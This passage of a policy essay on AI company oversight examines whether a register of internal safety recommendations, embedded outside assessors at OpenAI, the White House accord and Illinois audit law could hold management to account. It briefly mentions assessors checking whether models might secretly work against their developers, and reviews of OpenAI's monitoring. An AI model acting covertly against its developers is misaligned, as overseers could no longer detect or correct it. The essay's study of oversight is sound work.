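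Public rankings create similar pressure through reputation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies in six domains, and companies' positions change. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI came first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a variety of outside testers. This deserves credit, but a company could seek the same credit by signing up more testers on narrow terms. Grades across several domains are at least harder to manipulate than a single number. A ranking based only on acceptance rates would put a company at a disadvantage if its advisers asked for the most difficult changes.

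### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Whoever checks a register needs to be able to read it and talk to the people who made the recommendations in it. On 12 September 2026, after a similar pledge from Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that two of the four are accepting payment.

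| Assessor | What it will examine | Paid by OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Yes |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Yes |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after training | No |

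Evaluators' access varies. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. According to Infobae, the team can see code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. METR can set its own priorities within the one training run. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring more broadly, though the two had not agreed on the scope.

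Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the pilot's terms. For six weeks, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models and read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests and safety documents. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It can also ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The board's Safety and Security Committee receives the full findings.

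Apollo's rules for conversations would matter most to anyone checking a register. Zvi quotes a term that prevents Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager asked her not to submit a recommendation. If she had no written record of this, Apollo would need the company to confirm the story before publishing it. Apollo could usefully report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but readers would not learn what it was.

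Many researchers think these terms fall short of the September pledge. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can choose which staff some assessors speak to, and that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, recalled that while he was still at OpenAI, he watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after the pledge.

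OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, according to the US broadcaster NPR. The company expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Zvi thinks the pledge remains unmet, but he welcomes the pilots because OpenAI chose to run them and the assessors are credible. His more important criticism is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They will therefore learn rather little about what management does with advice, although they will learn a lot about the models.

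A dispute in December showed why even requests for access need a record. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, Apollo's Alex Meinke complained that OpenAI had reduced the audit's whole scope to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. A similar register of requests from Apollo would probably settle much of the dispute.

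### Whether management has to answer

None of the current arrangements, as publicly described, requires management to answer each recommendation or track what happens to it. OpenAI's protocol for assessors has headings on scope, security, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication, but none on replies to recommendations. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and the board's committee, but the examples given are about access and redactions. The most promising part is a longer assessment that OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold in early 2027, which would include information on how test results influence decisions to release a model.

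Anthropic's pledge also concerned access. METR's published work on the company, including a November report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research, shows that outsiders can reach public conclusions on a sensitive subject. Readers can track a few of the recommendations in METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, as described earlier. But that depends on METR taking care to publish two versions, and Anthropic has no known duty to reply.

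The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Associated Press describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). ITPro quotes OpenAI's statement that its new assessments support its commitments under the accord. A board committee would be a natural choice to keep a register because it could ask management about refusals, but no reported term of the accord requires the committee to keep one.

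Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that the state's SB 315 will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from 1 January 2028 and to publish summaries. The description doesn't mention replies to auditors' recommendations, and whether a company must reply would depend on the wording of the law. A company could also comply while rejecting many sensible recommendations from its own staff that go beyond what it is obliged to do, and an auditor checking compliance may have no reason to look at them.

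Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors examine how a company makes safety decisions, with access to governance records and interviews with staff. This is closer to what a register needs. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. At the highest, which they don't think is feasible yet, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage runs AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits and endorsed the Illinois bill, so he has an interest in the idea. The proposal is still useful as a list of what auditors would have to see.

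Each of these arrangements could require management to reply if one sentence were added to a contract or rule. The NTSB's 90-day limit for replies is a possible model, though AI companies would often need a shorter limit.

### What outsiders can score now

Without access to internal advice, researchers have mostly scored companies on promises they made in public. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses 16 companies that had signed a set of eight commitments dating from 2023. It divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its own models for dangerous behaviour or offers rewards for reporting flaws. A company scored a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

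The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The commitment with the lowest average score was protecting model weights from theft, at 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have security reasons to keep quiet about how they protect weights. A company could also raise its score by publishing a web page about something it had done for years. Still, the study is a fair test of how much outsiders can confirm, and it supports the researchers' argument that a promise should specify what evidence would show it was kept.

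Scores like these can't replace a record of internal advice. A company signs only commitments it is willing to accept, so the scores leave out proposals it would have refused. The commitments are also general, while a safety team's recommendations usually concern a particular model and a recent test result. A company earns the point on the internal testing indicator by running the tests, whether management accepts all of the resulting recommendations or none of them.

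### Objections to keeping a register

The most serious objection is confidentiality. If the company in the example published its entry in June, attackers would know to use free accounts until the end of September. The Straits Times notes that companies also worry that assessors will take their secrets to competitors. These are good reasons not to publish everything immediately, but much weaker reasons to keep a register from auditors. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and people they hire to break into their systems. When the researchers from METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring, they had an escort and used company devices that stayed on the premises.

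The risk of lawsuits may also distort the register. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents, according to ITPro. In a case like this, a written refusal of an urgent recommendation could be very damaging to the company. A company might encourage staff to give advice in person instead, which would make the register shorter and make the company look better.

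The company would still have emails and witnesses, though, so avoiding a register doesn't remove the legal risk. A record of reasons could also help a company that had good reasons for refusing advice. The risk is greatest for companies that refuse important advice and can't explain why, and a register is most useful for those companies. Lawmakers could offer other companies some protection. Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, without removing companies' liability for harm. Extending this to honest register entries is worth considering, but if the protection were too broad, companies could hide ordinary negligence in the register.

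If each entry takes two hours, the paperwork for 40 recommendations a year takes 80 hours, or two working weeks for one person. Testing and verification take much longer, but a company should do those anyway. The larger danger is that people fill in every field without thinking about it. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". Shorter entries for minor recommendations would help, although they would also give busy advisers a reason to call recommendations minor. An auditor could check for this by rereading a few of the short entries each year.

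### How much to publish

A company could publish the whole register, publish a summary, or show the register only to auditors. The table shows the invented entry under each option.

| Option | What the public would learn in June | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everything in the entry | It tells attackers where the gap is |
| Summary publication | Management partly accepted one high-urgency recommendation about misuse | Readers can't check whether "partly" is fair |
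| Auditors only | The auditor's opinion of the register as a whole | Readers have to trust the auditor and the terms of access |

Full publication would allow the most checking, but it could also make advisers more cautious about what they write. Summaries avoid much of this problem, though the company can choose a flattering one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Creates Oversight Board Featuring Sam Altman After Dissolving Safety Team* (2024) reported that OpenAI promised a public update on "adopted recommendations" when it set up a safety committee in May 2024. A list of only the adopted recommendations doesn't show how many were made, so nobody can calculate an adoption rate from it. The review by METR and Redwood had a similar weakness, because OpenAI received 61 pages while the public received a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

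Auditors can see more, but they may have little time. According to Mother Jones, the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own. Even in that time, auditors could learn something from a sample. If four of 40 entries are misleading and an auditor checks ten at random, the auditor has about a 70% chance of picking at least one of the four.

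Sampling entries won't reveal recommendations that are missing from the register. To find those, auditors have to start with test results, meeting notes and staff messages and check whether each serious concern led to an entry. OpenAI's current assessors would struggle to do this because none of them can read the company's internal messages.

The best arrangement is probably for auditors to read the whole register and a sample of the material behind it, and for the company to publish a summary with every total, including refusals and unanswered recommendations. The auditors would state publicly whether the summary was accurate. The company would publish full entries once they could no longer help an attacker. In the example that would be October, if the engineers have covered free accounts by then. If they are late, the company could use its own delay as a reason to keep the entry secret,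 so the auditors should also publish how many entries the company is withholding and how old the oldest one is.
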